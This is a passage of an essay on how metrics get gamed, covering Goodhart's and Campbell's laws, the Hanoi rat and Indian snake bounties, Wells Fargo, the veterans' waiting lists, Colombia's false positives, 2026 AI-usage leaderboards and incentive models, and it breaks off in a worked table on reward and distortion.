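# How people and organisations game metrics, and whether complex minds do it more

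## What gaming a metric means

Gaming a metric means raising a number that stands in for a goal in ways that do not serve the goal. It happens in schools, hospitals, police forces, banks and laboratories, wherever one party pays, promotes or funds another according to a count. Biologists and computer scientists have described something very similar in systems where nobody intends anything, which raises the question of how much of the problem is specific to people.

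Suppose a telephone company's goal is to solve its customers' problems. It can't see what happens in their homes after they hang up, so it counts the calls each clerk takes in a day. Anything observable that stands in for a goal is a proxy, and a proxy expressed as a number, such as this count, is a metric. The manager who bases pay on the metric is the evaluator, and the clerk is the agent. At first, a clerk takes 40 calls a day and solves 30 problems. The manager then offers clerks a bonus worth a fifth of their wages if they reach 60 calls a day. This bonus is the stakes, meaning what the agent gains or loses depending on the score. A month later, the clerk takes 60 calls a day and solves 28 problems, so the metric has risen by half while the outcome has worsened slightly. The gap is the difference between the progress shown by the metric and what has happened to the goal.

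### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The manager had some reason to trust her count, because before she paid for calls, the clerks who took more of them probably did solve more problems. People who write about such reversals usually invoke Goodhart's law and quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim about money.

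In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in other countries were also turning to monetary targets. They wanted low inflation but could not set it directly, so they aimed at the quantity of money. Money can be totalled in several ways, and each country tended to choose the total that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975, as Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst in the totals that the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line,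 based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The remark can apply even when nobody cheats. In a teaching dialogue from Lancaster University, hypothetical policy-makers try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, and have children whether or not they marry, so the old link between ring sales and births breaks down without any deception. Similarly, when a government controls one kind of financial asset, banks devise another.

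The American psychologist Donald Campbell worked on how governments could test their own social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he set out what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His police example illustrates both effects. Officers who answer for the share of crimes they solve can make that figure misleading by leaving a complaint off the books until they have solved it. They can also undermine justice by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to many other burglaries, some of which he may never have committed.

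Campbell proposed the law for at least the United States, and suspected that it was universal because Soviet factories judged by the weight of their output had produced only their heaviest items. He admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", but it included a comparison from Chicago, where people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, even though vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had almost none. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

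The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the famous sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. She was tightening a phrase that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes worse at telling students apart the more everyone expects them to get one. Her complaint differs from Campbell's and Goodhart's, though people who quote her rarely notice. If every student learned more and earned the grade honestly, education would have improved, but employers could no longer use the grade to choose among them.

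Strathern's sentence is also too strong if taken literally. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature without making temperature a bad measure, and that a campaign against smallpox can sensibly aim at the number of infections. He concludes that the trouble comes from targeting something that merely correlates with what one wants. This seems right as a reading of Goodhart, but it helps less with Campbell. A vaccination campaign has only reports of infections to go on, and a district officer whose career depends on a low figure has some say over what goes into those reports and a motive to falsify them, which nothing in the thermostat example has.

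Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell had the idea before Goodhart, because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim drops the qualifier and says that Campbell noted the problem first and Goodhart later noted it independently.

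Campbell's 1969 paper, *Reforms as Experiments*, supports Rodamar. Campbell warned that governments' use of administrative records as public indicators would lead to politically motivated changes in record keeping, and would tend to "make the indicators themselves the goal of social action". He gave the example of Orlando Wilson, who reformed the bookkeeping when he reorganised the Chicago police. Recorded petty thefts rose sharply but recorded homicides barely changed, which Campbell took as a sign that some measures are much easier to manipulate than others.

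Campbell preceded Goodhart by six years. But he credited Amitai Etzioni and Edward Lehman, writing in 1967, for the point about record keeping, and he later cited a 1956 essay by V. F. Ridgway on the harm that performance measures do. As early as 1940, Robert Merton had described officials who lose sight of their organisation's purpose. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart discovered the problem, but the narrower point about correlations that fail when they are used for control is Goodhart's own.

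### Why evaluators use proxies at all

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that it is often very difficult or impossible to avoid unreliable proxies by rewarding the goal itself, and they give three reasons. Most of the vocabulary used here also comes from their article, though they say "regulator" instead of "evaluator".

Many goals are hard to observe. A city that wants fewer rats cannot continuously count them. Even if it could, the total would not show which rat catchers to pay, and those who did nothing would share the credit for the others' work. The city therefore pays for something it can see and trace to an individual catcher.

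Consequences are hard to predict. To match a complex goal perfectly, a proxy would have to account for everything an agent might do and all the consequences, in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The call-centre manager could count solved problems instead and still miss that a quick fix in March causes a wrong bill in June.

The third reason is that choosing requires a ranking. An evaluator who wants to consistently promote the better of any two clerks must not prefer Ann to Ben, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Ann. Choices without such circles rank the clerks, and that ranking works like a single scale, however many considerations went into it. John and colleagues concede that some goals, especially collective ones, don't fit on one scale.

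This last argument proves less than the other two. It shows that a consistent evaluator acts as if she had one number in mind, which would be true even if she had perfect knowledge. It does not show that the number must be a bad guide, or that she must write it down. A manager who promotes people on her general impression of them is also using a proxy, and clerks can manipulate impressions as well as counts. Large organisations move from impressions to explicit numbers mostly because of their size. Davies observes that once a system is too big for one manager to keep track of, somebody has to take measurements and write reports. The alternative to a metric is usually some other proxy, so even a gross failure of a metric is not by itself a reason to avoid using metrics.

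### Four ways from 40 calls to 60

The manager sees the count go from 40 to 60. At least four different things could have happened at the clerk's desk.

The clerk may have got better at the job. She learns the fault-finding software, takes 60 calls and solves 45 problems, still three in four. This is the real improvement the bonus was meant to encourage, and any fair account of incentives has to include it.

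Or she may have shifted her effort from tasks that nobody counts to the one that is counted, which is called effort diversion. She stops writing notes for the next clerk, stops ringing people back, and hurries each caller off the line. All 60 calls are real. Whether the goal suffers depends on what the abandoned work was worth; if nobody read the notes, the company has gained. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) gives a public-sector example from the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas. From 1993 British local authorities had to publish 152 output indicators, and the one for helping elderly people with meals was the number of home helps. Some elderly people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but an authority could improve its score only by sending more home helps, so the indicator could reward real work that people wanted less.

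She may also have chosen easier cases, handling forgotten passwords herself and transferring billing disputes. American employment offices knew this as "creaming". Campbell reported in 1976 that when an office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the service. Creaming is hard to detect because every entry in the record is true and everyone in it got some help, while the people who lose out are not counted.

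Finally, she may have logged 20 calls that never took place. This is falsification, which changes the record but not the events it describes. The police officer who leaves a complaint out of the books also falsifies the record, by omission.

John and colleagues draw the structure as a causal diagram. Some actions raise both the proxy and the goal, some raise only the goal, and some raise only the proxy. An evaluator who rewards the proxy hopes for more of the actions that raise both. But she also gives the agent a reason to take actions that raise only the proxy, and she may lose some that raise only the goal, such as the notes and the return calls, because they now cost the agent money.

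The count alone cannot distinguish these cases. Somebody has to measure the goal independently, for example by telephoning a sample of customers. The evaluator may not want to check. Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result. The call-centre manager may also be judged on the number of calls.

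### Gaming, and failure without intent

Gaming a metric means raising it in ways that the agent knows, or could easily know, do not serve the goal. Of these responses, falsification qualifies almost by definition, while diverting effort and choosing easier cases qualify only sometimes. A clerk who drops the notes because her supervisor told her they were useless is not gaming the metric, even if the supervisor was wrong. The term does not imply blame, and John and colleagues put "gamed" in scare quotes because the agents can equally be described as responding rationally to their incentives. What an agent knows can be hard to judge, though, since people can come to mistake the metric for the goal, which researchers call surrogation.

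Proxy failure is a broader term than gaming. It covers any partial or complete divergence between a proxy and its goal caused by rewarding or selecting on the proxy, whether or not anyone intends it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into several statistical and causal variants, most of which can occur without anyone deliberately gaming the metric.

Selection can open a gap between a metric and its goal even when nobody games the metric. Suppose the call centre manager now pays no bonus and tells nobody that she is counting calls. Each December she dismisses the tenth of her staff with the lowest counts and hires replacements. No clerk changes how he works, but after some years most of the thorough clerks have gone and the naturally fast ones have stayed. The office takes more calls and may well solve fewer problems.

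Evolution works on organisms in this second way. John and colleagues' agents include plant embryos that a parent selects by a chemical signal, and peacocks that peahens choose by their plumage. None of them needs to know about a goal. If "distortion" meant gaming, the claim that humans distort more than bacteria or plants would be true by definition. Evidence could overturn the claim only if it compared proxy failure in humans with proxy failure in those other organisms.

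Even then, the comparison is difficult because somebody has to say what the goal is. A telephone company can announce its goal, but a biologist has to supply the peahen's. She may act as if she wanted the fittest possible offspring, but if the biologist chose a different goal, the peacock's plumage might count as a good proxy.

There is a serious argument for expecting metrics to be distorted more among people than among simpler organisms. John and colleagues hold that the gap between a metric and its goal stays limited where the evaluator is itself under selection. A peahen that chooses mates poorly, for example, leaves fewer descendants. Some human institutions face few constraints of that kind and can keep rewarding a bad metric for a long time. But this argument rests on a proposed mechanism, and it concerns institutions more than minds. Evidence is still needed on when the gap widens,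 and on whether distortion is more common in humans than in simpler organisms or humans just leave more records of it.

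## Case reports, from folklore to court findings

Much of what people know about gamed metrics comes from a few stories that writers on economics and management repeat. Court rulings support some of these stories, but nobody has found evidence for others.

### Cobras and nails

The most famous story, set in colonial Delhi, is apocryphal and has little historical evidence behind it, according to The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019). In the story, the British offered money for cobra skins, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001.

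Snake bounties did exist elsewhere in India. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, from the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traces them through old newspapers and government files. In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas, or threepence, for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March, and the year's bill came to £15,728. In May 1873 the government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper report on the cut mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money, but added that Madras had so much wild scrubland that hunters could hardly run out of snakes. The size of the bill is enough to explain the cut, even if nobody bred cobras.

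Officials still took the idea seriously. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) recounts that a doctor, Edward Nicholson, tested a reward in Bangalore in 1873. Villagers sent in bags of up to 20 cobras at a time when the reward was eight annas each, and far fewer when it was three. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would barely reduce the cobra population, while a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them. In 1877 the Bombay government refused to raise its rewards because it had "little doubt" that higher ones would encourage breeding. Nicholson and the Bombay government were both making predictions, and neither identified an actual breeder.

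Ten years later the Bombay government asked the local natural history society whether the rumours were true. Its secretary replied that they were "highly improbable", in a letter printed as Phipson (1887), *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He suspected that the rumours arose because forest people collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous and worth money. He thought the government should encourage this, though it may have been poor value for the government, since many hatchlings would have died before they could bite anyone. The rumour persisted, and in 1907 a member of the British parliament told the Secretary of State for India that rewards were known to encourage snake charmers to breed snakes. The minister did not address the point and replied that all such rewards in India usually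 cost less than £200 a year (Hansard, 1907).

The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the breeding almost certainly never happened. That is a little too strong, because villagers would have hidden the breeding, so the lack of a prosecution is weak evidence against it, and the group has a cause to defend. But it is up to those who tell the story to prove it, and they have produced only a rumour that officials repeated for decades. The group's research does mention documented cheating in some earlier wildlife bounty schemes, where the officials in charge falsified records and paid inflated claims.

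The story of the Soviet nail factory is also mostly a joke. In the usual version, planners set a target for the number of nails and the factory makes tiny ones, so they switch to a target for weight and it makes a few enormous ones. The enormous nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which cranes hold up a single nail and the manager explains that it fulfilled the plan. In 1957 *Newsweek* printed a version that placed the factory in a city on the Volga, which may have been reporting or a retelling of the joke. But Soviet targets did distort production. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that chandeliers were too heavy because the plan measured output in tons, and that sofas were too large because it measured output in roubles.

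Soviet court files document a cruder practice, in which managers reported goods that did not exist. It was so common that Russian had a word for it, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) studied it using once-secret archives. After a government decree of July 1946 ordered a crackdown, the courts heard 129 cases in four months and convicted 242 of the 249 defendants, sentencing four of them to death. These figures reflect prosecutors' zeal as much as managers' honesty, and several Soviet republics sent in no reports. Former Soviet officials interviewed in the 1980s described add-ons as widespread but usually small, because large ones were too dangerous. *Time* described a *Krokodil* cover on which a man fills milk cans at a water pump, each can already labelled as having met the plan.

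The folklore and the archives describe different ways of gaming a target. In the joke, a factory meets its target exactly but makes useless things, whereas the managers in court had lied about how much they produced. A planner who learned only from the joke would redesign the target but not send inspectors to check the reported output.

### Rat tails and typewriter keys

The Hanoi rat bounty is much better documented than the cobra story. The historian Michael Vann found the records by accident in the 1990s, while researching a history of the city in the colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence. He told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he had ordered a file on the destruction of animals. It held more than a hundred printed sheets recording how many rats were killed each day from the spring of 1902 to that July. The count was 500 on the first day, later reached 5,000 and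 8,000, and exceeded 20,000 on one day.

The file contained little explanation of the numbers, and Vann spent about six years finding memoirs, medical records and other papers that explained them. The French feared that rats on ships and trains would bring plague from China, and Hanoi's new sewers had given rats a home without predators. The city paid for dead rats. Officials then realised they did not want thousands of corpses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails, at about a penny each.

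That change made the metric much easier to game, since a rat can live without its tail. After about three months, the authorities noticed tailless rats running around outside the city. They then found people farming rats in suburban villages, and later a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. Cutting off a rat's tail and releasing it left the number of rats unchanged, while farming increased it. Smugglers may have killed their rats, but those weren't the rats Hanoi was paying to get rid of.

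Vann's sources establish that all this happened, but the daily totals cannot show how many of the tails came from farms or from outside the city. The evidence for the ending is also weaker. John and colleagues, relying on a 2003 article by Vann, write that people freed their worthless rats when the programme stopped and that the rat population surged. Nobody counted live rats in the sewers before or after, so a surge could only have been an impression.

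A smaller and less well-documented case comes from Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio. Norman Fast and Norman Berg described it in a 1975 Harvard Business School teaching case about the company. Lincoln paid most of its factory workers by the piece and at one time tried to do the same with its typists, fitting counters to the typewriters and paying by the keystroke. One typist began to earn much more than the others. It turned out that she ate lunch at her desk with one hand and hit the most convenient key with the other. Lincoln dropped the scheme.

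The anecdote concerns one unnamed woman, and people at the company probably embellished it in retelling. It is useful because it can be compared with Lincoln's factory, where the company kept piecework for decades and prospered. Factory workers who produced faulty parts had to repair them in their own time. A keystroke is worth nothing unless it forms part of a letter that somebody wanted, and the counter could not check that. Most people who retell the story leave out the factory, which makes it sound like an argument against paying anyone by results.

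### The AI leaderboards of 2026

The newest cases of this kind concern how much employees use AI tools. Companies measure this in tokens, the units of text that AI models process, each roughly four characters long. The evidence so far consists of press reports and company statements.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard on their own initiative and called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used about 281 billion, some 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at list prices. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee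 took the leaderboard down two days after the technology news site The Information reported on it, and Meta said it had not asked for this.

The widely quoted figure of 60 trillion tokens can't be used to measure how much gaming went on, because it combines useful and useless work. Meta's engineers had good reasons to use a lot of AI. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. If he was right, a high total might be a good sign.

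The evidence from Amazon is more direct, because employees there admitted to cheating. Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored people on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers, and staff set AI agents to do trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon had told them that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* that they worried managers watched it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained of too little AI use. Employees therefore respond to the stakes they believe they face, and a promise from head office may do little to change that belief.

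Amazon closed the Kirorank leaderboard in May 2026, saying it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Employees suspected the real reasons were the cheating and the cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

Amazon has not given up on the metrics. In October it published new guidance for its software engineers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the guidance calls counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and add complexity. It also calls it "appropriate" for engineers to use such metrics "with care and judgement" when they think about their careers and their organisation's performance. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) adds that managers should look at the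 bottom tenth of users to learn why they use AI so little, and at the top tenth to check that their output has also risen. The guidance does not mention whether the numbers affect formal reviews or promotions. Amazon still wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it has adopted a measure that tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code.

Amazon defends its metrics by saying that they have so far correlated well with the results that matter, because the teams that took up AI most eagerly are delivering more. Checking heavy users against their output is sensible, and it is roughly what the call-centre manager should have done. But the correlation is the kind of regularity that Goodhart warned about. Strong teams may have used more AI because they had more to build. If so, pushing a weak team up the rankings would raise its AI bill without raising its output.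 Neither Amazon nor Meta has published figures that could settle this, although a study of an AI-usage quota at a medical-device firm did measure the work as well as the usage.

### Wells Fargo

In three other cases, investigators with legal powers examined the records. The mildest case was at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States. The bank wanted customers to do most of their banking with it, because those with several accounts tended to be more profitable. It measured this by the number of products it sold per household, and its leaders aimed for eight. Managers set quotas for branches and individual bankers and compared their sales daily. Bankers who met their quotas earned bonuses, and those who kept missing them could lose their jobs.

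Many bankers could not sell that many products honestly, so they opened accounts customers had not asked for. They moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one and then back again, so that the new account would look active. They also ordered debit cards, chose the PINs themselves, and enrolled customers in online banking with invented email addresses.

In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published the bank's estimate that its staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. A wider review the next year raised the total to about 3.5 million, out of some 165 million accounts. Consultants identified the suspect accounts by their patterns of use, so the total probably includes some that customers requested and then forgot. It may also omit fraudulent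 accounts that looked normal.

Wells Fargo's own investigators warned in a 2004 internal memo that cases of "sales gaming" had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, according to a report the bank's independent directors published in 2017. The investigators suggested reducing or abolishing the sales goals. The bank kept the goals, and outsiders heard little about the problem until the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation in December 2013. The city of Los Angeles sued in 2015, and in September 2016 the city and two federal regulators imposed penalties of $185 million. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practices.

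Wells Fargo ended product sales goals for branch staff that October, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned the same month. In 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank at its existing size, and the cap lasted until 2025. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations. It admitted that between 2002 and 2016 unrealistic goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent.

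The first two million suspect accounts brought the bank only about $2.4 million in fees, which is tiny for a company of its size. But its executives also reported the number of products per household to investors as evidence of a successful strategy, and the Securities and Exchange Commission found that they had misled investors with it. Senior managers evaluated the branches but were themselves evaluated by the stock market, so an honest count would have hurt them too. That may help to explain why the 2004 memo changed so little.

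### The waiting lists at veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national network of hospitals for veterans. In 2011 it set a target that patients should get an appointment within 14 days, and it included the results in hospital executives' performance ratings, which affected their bonuses. It measured the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. A clerk at the hospital entered that date.

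This gave the hospitals an easy way to improve the figures. A clerk could look up the first free appointment, perhaps ten weeks away, and enter that same day as the patient's desired date, so that the computer recorded no wait. Clerks could also leave new patients off the official electronic waiting list and keep their names on printouts or private lists until an appointment became available.

Sam Foote, a doctor who had recently retired from the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, reported the practice to the department's inspector general and then to Congress and the press. The story broke in April 2014. In May the inspector general's staff published a check of the hospital's figures, for which they had reconstructed how long each of 226 sampled new patients had really waited. These patients had waited 115 days on average, while the hospital had reported 24. About 84% had waited more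 than 14 days, compared with the reported 43%. The investigators also found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list.

The problem was not limited to Phoenix. In a nationwide audit that the department published in June, 13% of scheduling staff said somebody had told them to enter a different date from the one the patient wanted. The auditors concluded that hospitals had too few doctors for their number of patients to meet the 14-day target. Headquarters had reason to expect this, because in 2010 one of its senior officials had listed various scheduling tricks in a memo to hospitals and told them to stop, and in 2012 congressional auditors had called the reported waiting times unreliable.

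The effect of the falsification on patients is harder to establish. Foote had alleged that up to 40 veterans died while waiting. In August the inspector general's doctors reported 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not conclusively say that the delays had caused any of the deaths. Patients would have faced a shortage of doctors even with honest records, but the false figures hid the shortage for several years from the people who could have paid for more doctors.

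Eric Shinseki, the department's secretary, resigned at the end of May. The department removed the 14-day target from its executives' performance plans. At the end of July, Congress approved about $16 billion, partly to hire staff and partly to let veterans see private doctors.

### Colombia's false positives

The worst documented case of a gamed metric comes from Colombia's war against left-wing guerrillas. The government's goal was security, but under President Álvaro Uribe, who took office in 2002, the army judged its units largely by how many guerrillas they killed in combat. Soldiers called a successful result a "positive". Units that reported kills earned leave and medals, and their officers improved their chances of promotion. Commanders who reported none came under pressure from their superiors. A 2005 defence ministry directive also set cash rewards for information that led to the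 killing or capture of members of armed groups, scaled by rank from top leaders to ordinary fighters.

Some soldiers met the demand by murdering civilians. Recruiters approached young men from poor families, often promising them work, and delivered them to an army unit far from home. The soldiers shot them, dressed some of them in guerrilla clothing, put weapons beside the bodies and reported a fight that never happened. Other victims were local farmers, indigenous people or people with disabilities. Colombians call these victims "false positives".

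Families and human rights groups had been reporting such killings for years, but the authorities mostly accepted the army's account. That changed in 2008, when the bodies of young men who had disappeared from Soacha, a poor city next to Bogotá, were found in graves hundreds of kilometres away near Ocaña. The army had recorded them as guerrillas killed in combat. One of the men, Fair Leonardo Porras, was 26 and had a learning disability. The men's mothers kept pressing the case. In October the government dismissed 27 soldiers, including three generals, and in November the head of the army, General Mario Montoya, resigned. By then the government had told the army to value captures and surrenders above kills.

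Estimates of the number of victims vary widely by source. Colombia's public prosecutors had identified 2,248 victims of killings between 1988 and 2014. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal set up under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, compared the prosecutors' records with those of other state bodies and victims' organisations. In 2021 it announced that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people in this way between 2002 and 2008 alone. Uribe disputes that number.

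Soldiers in a brutal war kill civilians for many reasons, and Uribe's government also sent the army into many more places, so the murders alone don't prove that the incentives caused them. Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson, James Robinson, Dario Romero and Juan Vargas tried to separate these explanations in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020). They compared Colombian municipalities before and after the pressure for kills increased. Some army brigades were led by generals and others by colonels, who could still hope for promotion to general. If the incentives mattered, false positives should have risen more under the colonels, and they did. They also rose more where weak local courts made punishment less likely.

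A nationwide increase in fighting would not easily explain this pattern. However, the study falls short of an experiment, because the army did not assign colonels at random and they may have served in places that differed in other ways. The economists also looked for gains in security, which was the goal. They found no discernible improvement during those years in the places with more colonels, and the local justice system there got worse. These findings suggest that the rewards achieved little of what the government wanted, which a description of the crimes alone could not show.

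In 2023 the peace tribunal charged Montoya with war crimes and crimes against humanity over 130 killings in Antioquia, in the north-west. In September 2025 it passed its first sentence in the false positives case, on 12 former members of the La Popa battalion, for 135 killings on the Caribbean coast between 2002 and 2005. Because they had admitted responsibility, their sentence under the peace agreement was eight years of restricted liberty, during which they must work on projects to repair some of the harm to the victims' communities. Defendants who deny responsibility go to trial and risk up to 20 years in prison.

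### Why the famous cases cannot give a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a method of gaming exists. It can also show the often small step that made the method work. Hanoi's officials stopped requiring the whole rat as proof of a kill. The veterans' department let hospitals supply the date from which it measured their delays, and the Colombian army relied on the soldiers who fired the shots to say whom they had killed. Anyone designing a metric can look for such steps in advance, and how common they are hardly matters for that purpose.

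Cases are much worse at showing how often people game metrics, because a case becomes known only if somebody complains and a newspaper or prosecutor decides to pursue the complaint. Nobody reports a target that works tolerably well or one that people game without being noticed, so the true rate could be lower or higher than the scandals suggest. When an investigation did produce a rate, it was often less dramatic than the headline. The 3.5 million suspect accounts at Wells Fargo were about 2% of the accounts the bank reviewed. The 13% of schedulers who reported being told to enter false dates are a large minority, and some of their colleagues may have preferred not to say.

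Most cases also can't show whether a metric did more harm than good. That would require knowing what the organisation would have achieved without the metric, and in Hanoi nobody knows how many rats the city had. Some of the bankers' sales were to customers who wanted the product, and some veterans may have got appointments sooner because of the target. Colombia is the exception, because economists later compared places where the pressure differed.

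The same selection affects any comparison between humans and other organisms. Newspapers and courts investigate only people, so even a long list of human scandals can't show whether people distort proxies more than birds or bacteria do. Estimating even the human rate requires whole sets of records, including those of schools, hospitals and companies that nobody had accused of anything.

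## What theory says widens the gap

Scandals show that metrics can fail badly, but they are a poor guide to when a metric will fail. Economists and statisticians study that question with models that specify what an evaluator rewards and what an agent can do, then work out how far the score will drift from the goal. A model can't prove what will happen in a real office, but it can give predictions specific enough to test.

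### Several tasks and one reward

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes an American insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. The company judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, which came mostly from customers who had received too little, since those who had received too much usually kept quiet. It also tracked how many claims its clerks paid within two days, which discouraged them from writing to a surgeon to ask which operation he had performed. New clerks soon learned the unofficial rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

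Kerr attributed much of this to managers' preference for simple, countable standards. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that the inconsistency often makes some sense, because large organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police department, for instance, may need its officers to do some "social work", and it can reward one goal while still hoping for the other. Anyone measuring a gap could therefore mistake a compromise for neglect. This argument does little to explain the insurance company's case, because the company did not benefit from overpaying claims.

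In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled the problem mathematically. They began by asking why many employees receive a fixed wage when standard theory implied that firms should pay for results wherever they could measure them. One of their examples was the American dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a teacher has limited time and attention to divide among all three.

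In their model, the best bonus depends on how much unmeasured work the measured work displaces. Suppose the tests measure basic skills without error, and nothing measures the rest. An extra hour of drill is worth 1 to the school and an hour of discussion is worth 3. If each extra hour of drill displaces half an hour of discussion, the best payment for an hour's worth of drill is 1 − (3 × 0.5), or −0.5. A negative bonus would reward teachers for lowering scores on purpose, so the school should pay nothing for test scores, even though it values basic skills and can measure them perfectly.

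If pupils who read well are easier to teach in a discussion, a bonus for reading may instead increase both reading instruction and discussion. In that case, the bonus should be larger than the value of reading alone would justify. Supporters and critics of test-based pay therefore disagree partly about the factual question of whether the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort or assist each other.

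Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can easily check whether her builder finishes on time but can't measure his care. Careless work is worth nothing to her. They assume that the builder enjoys some amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so for a flat fee he will divide it as she asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him give all his attention to speed, so the best contract has no such bonus. This could explain why deadlines with money attached are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and surprisingly rare in home renovation. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the builder is completely indifferent, though. A builder who took some pride in his joinery would ignore a small bonus and might give in to a large one.

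Real contracts fit the theory reasonably well. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their restaurants' sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A franchisee who lets the restaurant run down damages his own property, so the company can safely give him a strong incentive to increase sales. A salaried manager with the same incentive might neglect the building. This suggests that companies design contracts to avoid effort diversion, but it doesn't show how much diversion would have happened otherwise.

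### A distorted metric

Some metrics reward harmful work as well as diverting effort. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes metrics by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is random variation in the score that the agent can't control. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the score and those that serve the goal.

The call centre illustrates distortion. A clerk can put effort a₁ into finding faults and a₂ into hurrying callers off the line. Each unit of either adds one point to her count of calls, so the metric is a₁ + a₂. A unit of fault-finding is worth 1 to the company, while a unit of hurrying loses it 0.5 by annoying customers, so the true value is a₁ − 0.5a₂. Each extra unit of either kind of effort tires her more than the last, and the total burden on her is (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The company pays her b for each point on the metric.

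She increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earns. With this cost formula, a little more fault-finding costs her a₁ per unit and earns her b per unit, so she stops when a₁ = b. The same reasoning gives a₂ = b. The metric is then 2b, the true value is b − 0.5b = 0.5b, and the gap is 1.5b. Her effort costs her b², which the company has to cover in her pay or she will leave. The value net of her effort cost is therefore 0.5b − b².

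| Reward per point (b) | Metric | True value | Gap | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

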